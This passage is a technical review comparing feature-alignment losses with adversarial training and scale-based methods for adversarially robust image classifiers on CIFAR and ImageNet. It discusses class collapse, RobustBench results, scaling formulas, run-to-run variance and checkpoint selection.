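In two studies, feature objectives improved clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, than on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000, but they did not improve robustness more. Both gains should be larger on CIFAR-100, because a feature objective adds no images and can at best get more out of each one. Adv-DPNP gained about twice as much clean accuracy over adversarial training on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but less than half as much robustness. The two changes that Waseda and colleagues made to feature pairing raised clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and raised robustness by about the same amount on both.

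The data account is also a reason to prefer pairing to same-class losses. Pairing matches an image with its own perturbed copy, so it can use any image, labelled or not, while a same-class loss needs a label or a guess at one.

### The cost of a collapsed class

A same-class loss reaches its minimum when all images of a class have identical features. The features then encode only the label, a state known as class collapse. This doesn't reduce accuracy on the training labels, since the classifier head only has to predict the label, but it hurts performance when someone reuses the encoder for a task that depends on differences within a class, such as telling dog breeds apart.

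Jeong and Hero (2025), in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, tested for this loss of detail. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles, trained an 18-layer encoder on those two labels with the supervised contrastive loss, and then fitted a linear classifier for the original ten classes to its features. If each group had shrunk to a point, the classifier could at best have predicted one animal class and one vehicle class, which would be right for 20% of images. It scored 74.39%, so the encoder had kept most of the detail, although an encoder trained on all ten labels reached 93.47%. Some of that 19-point difference may be detail that the loss erased, and some is detail that the encoder could not learn from two labels. Separating the two would require a comparison with an encoder trained on the same two labels with cross-entropy.

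Jeong and Hero also added a term that keeps features from gathering too closely around the class average. It raised the ten-class score to 75.06%, and with all ten labels in training it raised accuracy from 93.47% to 93.90%. Complete collapse is therefore a poor description of what this loss does in practice, and spreading out the features within each class helps a little. They didn't test the term against attacks, so its effect on robustness is unknown.

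The clearest evidence that alignment can reduce clean accuracy comes from CLIP. In tests by Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, pulling pictures towards their class names gave the best clean accuracy on ImageNet but the worst on the other datasets. A network that only has to recognise its training classes would not lose accuracy this way, which may be why experiments confined to CIFAR rarely show the loss.

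The triplet loss may limit the damage, since it lets a class stay spread out. A projection head may also help, because the collapse can happen in the head and leave more detail in the encoder.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on some corrupted images, even without a same-class loss. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images under the heaviest simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. On average across all the corruptions in that benchmark, however, adversarial training helps.

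A large set of inputs can still map to a class whose training pictures have tightly clustered features. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20. Much of the set looks like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, the sets tended to have fewer dimensions in networks with higher robust accuracy. A same-class loss acts only on training pictures and their perturbed copies, so it doesn't directly constrain all the other inputs whose features fall near the same prototype.

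### The gains side by side

The next table lists the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255 for which the same testers also ran a baseline on a network of the same size. Changes are in percentage points.

| Method | Tested by | Baseline | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-DPNP | Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues | Adversarial training | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Hypersphere embedding | Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues | Adversarial training | −3.5 | −0.9 |
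| Robust proxy learning | Lee and Ro | Adversarial training | +0.7 | +1.9 |
| Triplet loss | Croce and Hein | Adversarial training | −0.9 | +3.4 |
| Graph loss | Li, Liu and colleagues | Adversarial training | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Graph loss | Li, Liu and colleagues | TRADES | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Contrastive loss, leaked rule | Bui and colleagues | Adversarial training with divergence | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| Feature pairing, finished method | Waseda and colleagues | TRADES | +6.6 | +0.5 |
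| Discriminator with classes | Yin and colleagues | TRADES | +1.5 | +6.0 |
| Feature scattering | Croce and Hein | Adversarial training | +2.8 | −7.4 |

The fixed-centre and prototype conformity losses are missing because Croce and Hein had no baseline of the same size for them. MOREL is missing because its published AutoAttack figures can't be right.

The discriminator method's six-point gain is the largest and the least believable. Its TRADES baseline scored 46.17%, but Croce and Hein measured 53.08% for a TRADES network of similar size, which is higher than the discriminator method's 52.13%. The other methods that improved robustness gained 0.5 to 3.4 points.

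All seven results from the method's developers are positive, but in the three rows from other people, robust accuracy rose once and fell twice. Developers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and they seldom publish a method that performs worse.

A method can also gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy, which TRADES already allows through its weight β. Zhang and colleagues found that raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points for each point gained under PGD. At that rate, clean accuracy should have fallen by about three points with the triplet loss and 1.5 with the graph loss, but it fell by only 0.9 and 0.5. Both losses therefore seem to improve the trade-off slightly, though the rate is only a rough guide because it comes from a different network and a weaker attack. Feature scattering gained 2.8 points of clean accuracy but lost 7.4 points of robustness,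 more than lowering β would have lost for the same gain.

Feature pairing produced the only large improvement in clean accuracy, 6.6 points, but the method also added a classification loss on clean images and separate normalisation layers, so alignment may account for only a small part of the gain.

### Model size and generated data

The networks at the top of RobustBench got there by other means. Its newest model dated from 2024 when Bunzel surveyed the ranking in July 2026, and these are the leaders in its public collection of models:

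| Dataset and budget | Leading network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94-layer wide network, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 70-layer wide network, Zekai Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR, a large vision transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 leader on 300 million generated images as well as the 50,000 real ones. They used TRADES at β = 5, following the recipe Zekai Wang and colleagues had used for the CIFAR-100 leader. TRADES does not compare an image with others in its class. MIMIR relies on masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture.

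Neither CIFAR leader uses a same-class feature loss, and nothing in the ImageNet leader's title or listing suggests that it does. Of the prototype and contrastive methods in the table of gains, only hypersphere embedding appears among the collection's 75 robust CIFAR-10 networks, where it ranks 59th.

Several entries on the CIFAR-10 list show what scale contributes:

| What changed | Clean | AutoAttack |
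|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network to 70-layer wide network, both with 100 million generated images | 87.35% to 88.74% | 58.50% to 66.10% |
| Better image generator, 70-layer network | 88.74% to 93.25% | 66.10% to 70.69% |
| Larger network and more generated images | 93.25% to 93.68% | 70.69% to 73.71% |

The last two rows compare networks from different groups, so other details of training may differ too. Even so, each step adds three to eight points of robustness without lowering clean accuracy. The first row starts from an 18-layer network with generated data that reached 58.50%, about nine points above the best 18-layer result from any of the alignment methods.

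Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs. With N parameters and D training images, the test loss under attack is roughly

A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where A, B, α and β are positive constants (this β has nothing to do with the weight in TRADES) and E is a floor that no amount of size or data removes. Generated images of higher quality lower both B and E. The formula helped them find a network with less than a third of the parameters of the previous leader, which beat it by 0.9 points for the same computing effort. But it also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, close to their estimate for people, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network used a little over 10²¹.

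A feature objective might affect any part of this formula. If it only makes better use of scarce images, its benefit should shrink as D grows, and a two-point gain at 50,000 images could vanish at 300 million. The benefit would last if the objective lowered the floor instead. The gains in the table all come from the ordinary training set, so we can't tell from them which effect is responsible.

#### A correction at the top of the list

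Bunzel ranks a different network, MeanSparse, first on all three datasets. MeanSparse adjusts the features of a trained network without any further training loss, and he lists its robust accuracy as 75.28% on CIFAR-10, 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet. RobustBench now lists 73.10%, 42.25% and 58.92%. It ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated so far, so a tailored attack probably broke more images than AutoAttack had. On the new figures, MeanSparse is 0.4 to 0.6 points less robust than listed networks with the same underlying architecture. A two-point lead under AutoAttack can therefore disappear, and most of the gains from feature alignment are no larger than that.

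### Training cost, repeat runs and checkpoints

The attack accounts for nearly all the computation in robust training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The feature loss itself adds very little. Comparing all pairs among 256 feature vectors of length 512 takes about 33 million multiplications, while an 18-layer network needs several hundred million to process a single image. A method adds more computation when it needs extra passes through the network, as Mao and colleagues' search for close negatives does.

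Reducing the computation spent on the attack during training may be a better use of effort than aligning features. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast method, which uses a fraction of the computation of a multi-step attack. Every 18-layer network used for the table of gains scored lower, though the training recipes differ.

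The same work shows why a single run can mislead. Without a safeguard, the network suddenly lost its robustness during training in half of the fast method's runs. With the safeguard, all four runs succeeded, and their AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Waseda and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.47 points over five runs of their pairing method.

These figures indicate how large a gain in the table must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If single runs vary by 0.47 points, the difference between two single runs varies by 0.47 × √2, or about 0.66, so a gain has to exceed roughly 1.3 points. With a spread of 0.20, the threshold is about 0.6. The triplet loss's gain exceeds both thresholds. Adv-DPNP's exceeds only the lower one, and Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues give no spread for their results. Adv-DPNP led adversarial training by 0.5, 0.5,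 0.2 and 1.0 points at budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, so its lead was largest at the usual budget of 8/255. Settling such cases would take few runs. With a spread of 0.47, two runs of each method are enough to detect a difference of one point, and eight are enough for half a point.

The choice of checkpoint, the saved copy of the network that researchers test at the end, can matter as much as the choice of loss. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit late in training, so many researchers save the network after every epoch and keep the best copy. This is sound if they choose it using separate validation images, as the fast-training study did with a 10-step PGD attack, but choosing it using the test images inflates the result. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measured accuracies varied independently by 0.3 points, the highest-scoring one would look almost half a point better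 than it is.

The comparison is also unfair if one method gets this selection and its baseline doesn't. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues avoided the problem by training every method for 110 epochs and cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, so training ended soon after the cuts, before the models could overfit much. The triplet loss's lead, the largest credible gain in the table, comes from a comparison without that safeguard.
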